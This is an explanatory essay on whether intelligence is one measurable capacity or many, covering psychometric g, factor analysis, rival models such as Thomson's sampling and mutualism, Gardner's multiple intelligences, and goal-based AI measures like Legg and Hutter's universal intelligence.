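# Is intelligence one measurable capacity, or many abilities bound to varied human ends?

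## What would it mean for intelligence to be one thing?

Intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to learn, reason, understand and solve problems. Psychologists have tested people for it since the early twentieth century, but psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have not agreed on a definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which seeks one definition fit for comparing humans with AI, considers six candidates: whatever IQ tests test, solving complex problems, optimising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. The disagreement is about what intelligence is as well as how to word its definition. On the single-capacity view, intelligence is one capacity, of which people, animals and machines have more or less. On the pluralist view, it is many abilities, tied to contexts and ends, which no single measure captures. An end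 here is something an agent aims at for its own sake.

Which is the most intelligent, a chess champion, a nurse or an ant? Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. A gifted nurse on a night ward notices that a patient who was chatty at ten is silent at midnight, judges that this matters more than the alarm at the next bed, and knows what to say to the family. A desert ant foraging over ground without landmarks tracks the distance and direction of each stretch of its trip, and finds its way home by reversing their sum.

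Carlsen, the nurse and the ant are hard to rank by intelligence, even if the ant seems to belong last. The nurse would lose to Carlsen at chess, Carlsen might be useless on the ward, and either of them could get lost in the ant's desert. Even Carlsen's strength at chess depends on whom he is compared with. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that a program far stronger than Carlsen is no longer hard to write, and conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Some writers go further and hold that "intelligence" is a value-laden word, so any ranking partly reflects which abilities the speaker values. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this position.

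### Four claims

Someone who says that Carlsen is more intelligent than the ant may be making up to four claims. The one-capacity claim is that Carlsen and the ant share a single underlying capacity. The measurement claim is that a number can express how much of it each has. The ranking claim is that such numbers put people, animals and machines in one order. The independence claim is that how intelligent an agent is does not determine what it aims at. People often treat these as one claim, but some could easily be true without the others.

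A decathlon score would still measure and rank athletes if no single capacity lay behind the javelin and the 1,500 metres. Psychologists can likewise compute g, the general factor, which summarises the shared variation in people's scores on different mental tests, without deciding whether it is also a capacity. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends its proposed measure in a similar way. It argues that if intelligence is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anybody draws it, the measure captures it, and that if intelligence is not a natural kind, the measure still picks out a physical quantity with explanatory value. The measure does not require anyone to specify goals, because the quantity is meant to be the computing capacity that makes reaching goals possible. But many physical quantities have explanatory value, so the argument for the second case gives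 a sceptic no reason to accept that this one is intelligence.

One can also keep the idea of general intelligence but give up the single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take general intelligence to be the ability, which comes in degrees, to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They reject the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, somewhere on a line from less to more intelligent. Suppose somebody lists every type of cognitive task, decides how much each should count, scores a system on all of them and combines the results into an overall intelligence of 3.56. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and would give a very different number. Some comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess program is narrower than a human being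 on almost any plausible metric, and if one system beats another at every task, any sensible weighting will put it ahead. When each is better at something, as with Carlsen and the ant, the ranking depends on the weights.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, combines the claims differently. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. Yet he also says that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are separate things, which is close to the independence claim but concerns one motive rather than ends in general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. He argued that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable,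 given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, one about what an architecture could learn without limits and the other about what people manage within them. Goldfeder and colleagues still want to measure intelligence, by scoring systems on how fast they adapt to new tasks.

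One can also accept that machines might surpass us in general intelligence and still resist the independence claim. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a given goal, from human-like general intelligence, which they expect to include reflecting on goals and sometimes revising them. They accept the independence claim for instrumental intelligence but think that extending it to general intelligence would need substantial new arguments.

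### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the fullest statement of the opposition in AI. What they call intelligence realism holds that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism holds that there are several such processes, that they are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and that researchers can understand each one only within the ecological and evolutionary setting that helps make it what it is. On this view, comparisons of intelligence across systems are impossible or meaningless.

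Both positions are stronger than the plain single-capacity and pluralist views. A psychologist may well believe that humans have one such capacity and doubt that ants have a lesser version of it. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can believe intelligence is real without believing it is one thing, but they combine the two beliefs because they usually occur together in AI research. Their three realist claims don't include the independence claim, so a realist in their sense could still think that a very intelligent being would care about some things and not others.

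Their example is the desert ant, whose method of navigation suits open desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks serve better. They infer that what counts as optimal depends on the context. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is an observer's description of two creatures that do not share a problem. The ant is a rather weak argument against a universal optimum, because the example doesn't rule out an agent that navigates like the ant in the desert and by landmarks in the woods, and a realist would rank that agent above both specialists. The point about shared problems is harder to answer, because a ranking across species needs tasks that are the same for each of them.

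Researchers seldom state their view of intelligence, so Oldenburg and colleagues provide a rubric for inferring it from how those researchers work. The rubric has eight dimensions, and these five are the easiest to spot. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems.

| What to look at | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Adds up scores across domains | Scores each domain, then ranks overall | Scores each domain and refuses a total |
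| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | Treats comparison across systems as a category error |
| Larger models score better | A sign of convergence on general intelligence | Progress, with gaps | A closer fit to particular benchmarks |
| Failures | An engineering problem, or too little data or scale | Some architectural, some fundamental | A fundamental mismatch |
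| AI risk | General AI, and universal principles for controlling it | Both long-term and near-term risks | Near-term risks in particular settings |

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the two readings by contrasting Sébastien Bubeck's team with Melanie Mitchell. Bubeck's team took the breadth of the language model GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence, while Mitchell warns against treating each narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. The contrast is real, but Mitchell's paper is from 2021 and the GPT-4 paper from 2023, so they were not looking at the same results.

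The rubric is better at identifying how researchers work than what they believe about intelligence. Someone who adds up benchmark scores may just want a short leaderboard, without believing that intelligence is one thing. A researcher may think that one process underlies all intelligence and still test it domain by domain, because no universal measure is feasible yet. Another may think that there are many incommensurable forms and still break each into algorithms to study it. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for both combinations and treat the distinction as a spectrum.

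Oldenburg and colleagues also see a problem with thorough pluralism. If "intelligent" means having cognitive strategies that let a creature adapt successfully, and the only standard is the creature's own niche, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, including ants and slime moulds. The word then applies too widely to explain anything. They suggest that a pluralist would do better to ask how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its makeup and surroundings, and how innovative it is compared with them. Desmond and Haslam open *What is intelligent life?* with a list that runs from slime moulds and shrimp to border collies and ChatGPT, and ask whether all, some or none of these have intelligence. The philosopher Tim Crane comes close to answering "none". In the abstract of a talk, *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, Crane argues that theorists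 cannot do much with the concept and that, in a sense, the word names no psychological category.

The worry is justified if a pluralist makes survival the only test of intelligence. A pluralist can avoid it by requiring that anything intelligent meet some condition, such as being able to learn or handle concepts, and denying only that everything that meets the condition can be ranked in a single order.

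### Abstractions and ends, or one quantity to maximise

One pluralist view holds that to be intelligent is to form, grasp and apply abstractions in the service of ends that are plural, changing and unpredictable. An abstraction is a concept or pattern that keeps some features of particular cases and ignores the rest, so that it applies to new cases. A child who has met several dogs forms the concept "dog" by keeping what they share, such as four legs, and ignoring the colour of their fur. She grasps the concept when she knows what follows from it, for instance that a dog will probably bark. She applies it when she recognises a dog of a breed she has never seen. Her ends are plural because she wants company, wants to stay unhurt, and is curious about animals for their own sake, and these do not reduce to a single end. They are changing because her ends at thirty will differ from her ends at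 five. They are unpredictable because nobody could have listed the later ends beforehand, so her concepts have to be good for uses she has not thought of yet.

No single school holds every part of this view. The dog example comes from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025). *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) distinguishes thirteen operations, including forming a concept, drawing inferences from it and extending it to new instances. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls abstraction perhaps the most basic operation behind general intelligence, because it turns recurring structure into parts a mind can reuse. The clause about ends has other supporters. In the forum discussion *I reject the notion that one can factorize intelligence from goals*, one participant interprets the view under debate as the claim that varied and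 complex goals are part of what makes an intelligence general. The best arguments for unpredictability are older. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that no one can know in advance which way of life will suit a person, and on Karl Popper, who argued that we cannot anticipate today what we shall only know tomorrow. Mill and Popper were writing about value and knowledge, however, so applying their point to intelligence takes a further step.

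The part of the view about abstraction does not lead to pluralism on its own. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases intelligence on a property of analogy, how alike the members of a concept are, and proposes a single framework for measuring it in humans, animals and machines. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades tasks, from level zero upwards, by how much they require forming new concepts. If skill with abstractions comes in levels, a defender of the single-capacity view can accept everything said about the dog. The pluralist's case therefore has to rest largely on the variety of human ends.

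The opposite picture is the maximising optimiser, an agent that always picks the action it expects to yield the most of one quantity. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and an action's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). If utility is the number of paperclips, the optimiser would choose an even chance of ten paperclips or none, with an expected utility of 5, over a certain four, with an expected utility of 4. Intelligence on this picture is skill at getting such choices right, and the best-known definition of this kind, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, makes it an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The quantity to be maximised is set from outside and, as Müller and Cannon stress, stays fixed however clever the agent becomes. *The Superintelligent Will*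 (Bostrom 2012) gave the claim that intelligence and goals are independent its standard form, the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, Bostrom's term for an end. The thesis would extend to a superintelligence, which Bostrom later defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pluralist would first dispute the assumption that minds can be ordered by level of intelligence, before getting to the goals. A paperclip maximiser might still form the concept of a dog, and even become an expert on dogs, but only as an instrumental goal, because dogs had some bearing on the number of paperclips.

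## Do human test scores reveal a single capacity?

The strongest evidence for the single-capacity view comes from more than a century of mental testing. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as defining words and picturing a rotated shape. Almost all psychologists accept this pattern, but they disagree about what causes it.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904, from a few small groups of schoolchildren. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured how small a difference in pitch, brightness or weight each of the 24 oldest children could detect. He compared the results with their teacher's ranking of how clever they were, and with two children's rankings of their schoolmates' common sense. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he compared the boys' places in examinations with their results on a pitch test and their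 ranking in music. The numbers below are the correlations he found at the preparatory school. A correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

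All the correlations were positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Oddly, a boy's rank in music correlated more strongly with his rank in Classics (0.63) than with his ability to tell notes apart (0.40).

Spearman then corrected for errors of measurement, which pull correlations towards zero. In the village, the rankings for intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25, so he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got about 1. He concluded that the element common to the different kinds of intelligence was exactly the same as the element common to the senses. Twenty-four children are too few to support a correction that nearly triples the raw figure, and Spearman wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted his general law. He wrote that dissimilar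 intellectual activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and much of the later dispute is about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

### How factor analysis produces g

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, accounts for many correlations with a few unobserved variables, or factors. In Spearman's model, each test score is a weighted amount of one general factor, g, plus something specific to that test:

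score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

The weight λᵢ is the test's loading, or its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For the preparatory school, the loadings are about 0.96 for Classics, 0.75 for maths, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. With this one number per subject, the model reproduces Spearman's table quite well. It predicts a correlation of 0.62 between Classics and music, where he observed 0.63, and 0.50 between maths and pitch, where he observed 0.45.

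A smaller example shows how researchers calculate the percentage of variance they attribute to g. Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and that each has a variance, or spread, of 1, for a total of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible, and here it weights them equally. The variance it captures, its eigenvalue, is one test's correlation with itself plus its correlations with the other three, or 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. This is 62.5% of the total, and the other three components capture 0.5 each. A common factor in Spearman's sense explains only the variance the tests share, so each test's loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the total variance. Researchers use both methods, so their percentages are not always comparable.

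Both methods were bound to find a general factor (g) here. In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kovacs and Conway point out that when all the correlations between tests are positive, this mathematically guarantees a factor that correlates positively with every test. Spearman's empirical discovery was that the correlations are positive, and g follows from that.

### The case for one capacity

The positive correlations between tests are robust. Hundreds of studies have found them, and g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance when a large sample takes a diverse set of tests. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* derives g from four short tests for 76,783 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. This g explained 38.9% of the variance, and estimates of g from other choices of tests correlated with it at 0.8 or more.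 The 38.9% is modest, because the first component of four uncorrelated tests would still capture 25%. If g was a first component here, the average correlation between the tests was no more than about 0.19.

Johnson and colleagues (2004) tested whether g depends on the choice of tests by comparing three separate batteries, or collections of tests. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) later summarised the general factors from the three as completely correlated. Johnson and colleagues also describe a related study in which Robert Thorndike inserted each of 17 tests into six different batteries and compared the tests' loadings. The loadings from one battery correlated with those from another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.83.

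These results are good evidence against the idea that each battery creates its own g. They are weaker evidence that g is one capacity, because total scores from broad batteries of positively correlated tests will correlate strongly whatever causes the correlations between tests. If every test correlates with every other at 0.5, the totals of two batteries with no tests in common will correlate at 0.8 when each battery has four tests, and at 0.95 when each has twenty.

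Tests also form clusters that a single factor cannot explain. Vocabulary scores, for instance, correlate more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes a synthesis of hundreds of data sets that the American psychologist John Carroll published in 1993. He arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and g at the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, today's standard version, has 16 broad abilities under g, according to *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026). They include fluid reasoning (roughly, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge. The hierarchy describes test scores much better than Spearman's model does, but Kovacs and Conway note that a model with correlated broad abilities and no g above them can usually describe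 the same data.

About half the variance in test scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Scores also predict how well people do at school and, less strongly, at work. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and in 2007 reported a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in their test scores at age 11 and their overall results in national examinations at 16. For job performance, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's much-cited 1998 estimate of the correlation was 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates had overcorrected for flaws in the data, and lowered the figure to 0.31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 66% for the school figure and about 10% for the revised job figure.

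Even for schooling, g may not explain everything. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) examines how 20 traits are genetically related to g. Educational attainment was one of five whose pattern suggested links to particular abilities as well as to g. Nor does predicting an outcome make something its cause. A credit score predicts who will fail to repay a loan, but it isn't a quantity inside the borrower that causes them to repay.

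### Summary or cause

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes the existence of g as largely undisputed. That is true of psychometric g, but psychological g is a disputed hypothesis about what produces the correlations.

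*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) makes clear that the direction of explanation depends on whether g, the general factor, is a cause of test scores or a summary of them. If g is a cause, having a lot of it explains why a woman does well on several tests, whereas if it is a summary, her g is high because she does well on them. A country's average temperature is a summary of this kind, since it rises when towns get warmer but doesn't cause them to warm.

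A summary score, like a decathlon score, can measure and rank the people who took the tests without reflecting a single cause. The claim that g is one capacity does require such a cause, and nobody has found one that accounts for most of g. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, proposed the speed of mental operations. Kovacs and Conway think the integrity of white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, is a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

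### The same correlations without a common cause

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice in 1916 to show that a general factor can appear when there is no general ability. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, that people vary in each of them, and that every test draws on a random half. A person's score on a test is the total over the bonds it draws on. Two tests use 500 bonds each and share about 250 of them, so their scores will correlate at 250/500 = 0.5. In general, if two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of N bonds, they share p₁p₂N on average, and the expected correlation is

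r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Four such tests reproduce the earlier example exactly, with a first component that captures 62.5% of the variance. No bond has to appear in every test. In a battery of twenty tests, the chance that a given bond appears in all of them is less than one in a million.

Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that Thomson's and Spearman's models could not be distinguished statistically, though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Jensen and Hans Eysenck had other objections to Thomson's sampling model. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should presumably draw on few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards correlate only modestly with scores for repeating them backwards, although the two tasks seem to share nearly everything. Thomson also never tied his bonds to any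 psychological process, so it is hard to say which tests should share many of them.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) makes the more basic objection that Thomson merely restated Spearman. The expected correlation √(p₁p₂) is √p₁ × √p₂, the product of two loadings, just as in Spearman's model. Tredoux also argues that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability. The algebra is right, but 1,000 independent bonds are not a single capacity, because two people could have the same total and be strong in different ones. Tredoux is more convincing about mechanism, pointing out that Thomson never explained how a mind would recruit the right number of bonds for each problem, divide the work among them and combine the partial results.

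Thomson's tests correlate because they overlap. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest instead that the abilities themselves become correlated as a child grows up, because they help one another. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and borrow its equation from the ecology of cooperating species:

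dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given limits such as the speed of neurons. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds growth due to other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j contributes.

Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, at xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The main simulation has 16 abilities, with an average K of 3 and every M set to 0.05. An average ability therefore settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which is 12, four times the level it would reach alone. Each simulated person gets 16 independent values of K, so a high limit for one ability doesn't predict the limits for the others. Solving the equations shows that each final ability is proportional to its own K plus a fifth of the sum of all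 16 K values. Because the abilities share this sum, they correlate at about 0.51 even though their limits are independent.

Van der Maas and colleagues ran this simulation with 1,000 imaginary people and found correlations close to 0.5 between abilities. In a second simulation, they removed the mutual help and gave each person correlated values of K to represent a common cause. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted both sets of data well. The correlations vanished when there was neither mutual help nor correlated values of K. When they made the help stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), they got four broad factors with g above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

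Van der Maas and colleagues argue that the shared sum is not one variable that people have more or less of, so a defender of g cannot treat it as g under another name. One person's sum may be high because of memory, another's because of language, and a third's because no ability has a particularly low limit. If so, researchers looking for the biological basis of g would keep finding small contributions and no single source, which is roughly what has happened. Still, the simulations show only that mutual help could produce the pattern, and the paper does not fit the model to real people's scores.

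Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory returns to sampling, but with psychological processes in place of anonymous bonds. Some of these are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and tests of many kinds draw on them. Others are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial processes, and fewer tests use them. No single process features in every item on every test. The probability of solving an item is

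P = Πₗ 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)))

where l runs over the domains that the item involves, m over the processes within each domain, θ is the person's level on a process, b is the difficulty and a is how sharply success depends on ability. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, because the terms add up, but not across domains, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that someone has a 0.9 chance of coping with the spatial side of a puzzle and a 0.5 chance of coping with its executive demands. She solves it with probability 0.45, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 0.5. The executive processes are a bottleneck, so people who are strong in them tend to do better on many kinds of test. Tests within a domain correlate more strongly because they share specific processes too.

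Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ on this theory as an index of several abilities, not a measure of a general one. The objection in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) has some merit. If a small set of executive processes limits performance on nearly everything, the theory comes close to the "group of Functions" that Spearman was prepared to accept. How pluralist the theory is depends on how many executive processes there are and how independently they vary, but Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box.

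Tests that each measured only one process could in principle separate these explanations, but such tests appear impossible to build. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) points out that they would not correlate at all if sampling were the whole explanation. They would still correlate if abilities help one another to grow.

### Recent evidence on the cause

*The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) reports an average genetic correlation of 0.45 among 12 tests, which means that many of the same genetic variants are associated with good scores on different tests. The average correlation with the other tests was 0.19 for tests of reaction time and 0.61 for tests of fluid reasoning. After the analysts removed the genetic effects of general cognitive ability (g), the average correlation among the 12 tests fell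 to −0.07.

This large drop is to be expected, because removing a general factor from positively correlated tests usually leaves an average correlation near zero, whatever produced the correlations. The original 0.45 is more informative, because it shows that the positive manifold extends to genes. A common cause would explain this, but so would mutualism, since a gene that improves memory will indirectly improve the abilities that memory helps to grow.

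The strength of the positive manifold can also change within a few years. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024), Austrians' test scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between their abilities weakened. A single capacity could still underlie those scores if people had come to differ less in it. But the share of variance that g explains depends on who takes the tests and when, so it is hard to treat it as a fixed fact about the human mind.

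### Thurstone, Gardner and Sternberg

Some psychologists have proposed a list of separate capacities instead of a single one. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described a set of "primary mental abilities", which he took to be uncorrelated. They turned out to correlate with one another, and these correlations pointed back to a general factor one level up. Thurstone's abilities were still useful, and in a sense they survive in Carroll's middle layer.

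Robert Sternberg proposes three intelligences: analytical, creative and practical. With support from the US College Board, which runs the SAT, he and his collaborators developed tests of creative and practical intelligence, which ordinary tests neglect. Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* describes one task, thinking up a caption for an untitled cartoon. Such tests could show that IQ leaves out something valuable. To show that creative and practical intelligence are separate from g, Sternberg would also need to show that they correlate weakly with it.

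Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is the best-known pluralist view and the easiest to test. Gardner proposes eight relatively separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (classifying things in nature). If the eight are independent, tests of different intelligences should hardly correlate. In *Beyond g*, Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) gave 200 people two tests of each intelligence and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. The tests of the eight intelligences correlated positively with one another and shared a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalistic domain loaded most heavily on that factor, although Gardner lists those two intelligences separately. Every purely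 cognitive test correlated with the measure of general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not.

Gardner disputed the study in the same issue of the journal, and Visser and her colleagues responded there. His usual answer to the positive manifold, quoted by the test seller RIOT IQ in *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind*, is that most tests rely mainly on linguistic and logical faculties, whatever they are supposed to measure. That is plausible for a written test of how well someone understands other people. But Visser and her colleagues included nonverbal measures for most of the domains, and the correlations persisted. Also, if Gardner treats every test that correlates with the others as linguistic or logical, it is hard to see what result could count against his theory.

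The musical and bodily results are better for Gardner because they suggest that some skills are fairly separate from g. They conflict, though, with Spearman's finding that musical ability correlated closely with performance in Classics. His rankings covered only boys who were taking music lessons, and may partly reflect diligence in lessons generally. A defender of g can accept the separation and deny that musical or bodily skill is intelligence, but then g is general only among abilities that already count as intellectual.

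Gardner also has an objection that does not depend on correlations. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (2006), Gardner and Moran argue that the main factor in IQ tests predicts success at school and on other pencil-and-paper tests far better than it predicts success in the wider world. The figures for schooling and job performance fit that description, but a correlation of 0.31 with job performance is not negligible. In *Addressing Critics of MI Theory*, Gardner rejects outright the idea that a short test could determine someone's intellect or potential, though few psychologists who use g would claim that it could.

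### From many people to one mind

All the correlations so far describe differences between people. Kovacs and Conway illustrate the limits of such evidence with a man called John. The correlations support the claim that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation. They don't support the claim that John used his general intelligence to answer both. Similarly, tall people tend to have both longer arms and longer legs, but they use different limbs to wave and to walk.

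A pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Experienced typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy go together across typists. Yet any one typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. Correlations between people can also miss an ability that everyone depends on. If everyone had the same memory span, memory would contribute nothing to the correlations between tests, even if every item required it. By the same reasoning, Kovacs and Conway say that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have cognitive abilities but would have no g, because g describes differences between people.

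Evidence about how one mind works has to come from elsewhere, and some of it counts against a single ability used in every task. Damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. This would be very hard to explain if a person used one ability for both. Gardner (2026), in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*, points to new data that separate linguistic from logical-mathematical ability as well. But the mutualism model shows that separate abilities can still correlate strongly across people, so a dissociation is not evidence against psychometric g.

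It does not refute every causal version of g either. Jensen denied that g is a mental process, because one could discover a process by observing a single person, whereas a factor appears only when one observes several. He thought g reflected a property that many separate processes share, such as their speed. Similarly, a slow processor would make every program on a computer run slowly, even though the programs are separate and any of them could fail on its own. If g is like that, the single-capacity view is partly right about why people differ, but wrong that each person thinks with a single capacity.

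Experiments that change one ability and track the others would be more informative than more correlations. If abilities strengthen one another as they develop, teaching a child better strategies should eventually improve her memory, and perhaps her reasoning too. But if abilities correlate only because they all depend on something like neural speed, improving one should not change the others.

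## Can success at reaching goals be added up into one score?

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it has no clear meaning for an ant or a chess program. AI researchers who want a measure that applies to anything that acts have usually based it on success at reaching goals. In *Responsible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, which people choose. If the objective is to get as much as possible of one quantity, a perfect machine of this kind is a maximising optimiser.

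Ranking by success rate alone would put a thermostat above a doctor, since thermostats nearly always reach their goal and doctors often fail. A sensible measure also has to account for how hard the goals are, or how many different goals the agent could reach.

### Success in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to measure how hard an outcome was to reach. List everything that could have happened, rank the outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. The fewer there are, the smaller the target it hit. A logarithm converts this into bits:

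optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Eight different books can be arranged on a shelf in 40,320 ways. If a robot's goal is alphabetical order, only one of those arrangements meets it, so success scores about 15.3 bits. If its goal is only to have the atlas on the far left, 5,040 arrangements meet it, and success scores 3 bits. Because the calculation uses each agent's own preferences, it can compare a robot whose goal is tidy shelves with a program whose goal is to win at chess.

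The number of bits also depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose a driver could arrive at any minute between nine and ten, cares only about arriving by quarter past, and succeeds. If we count two equally weighted outcomes, on time and late, her target is one of the two, which gives 1 bit. If we count sixty equally weighted minutes, her target covers fifteen of the sixty, which gives 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several measures of this kind, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. That is reasonable, but a driver who does nothing never arrives, so on this default an arrival by quarter past would score infinitely many bits. Another default, such as setting off at a random time, would give a modest number.

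Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it depends on the resources an agent uses and the range of domains in which it succeeds, as well as on bits. When a commenter pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, he replied that he did not mean raw optimisation power in an arbitrary domain. The post has no formula for combining bits from different domains.

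### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) do combine success in different settings. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined that ability mathematically. At each step, an agent acts and its environment responds with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because it always seeks reward and has to find out what brings it, much as a dog learns a trick for treats.

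The agent's score is a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all environments μ in E

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | An environment, as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
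| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit |

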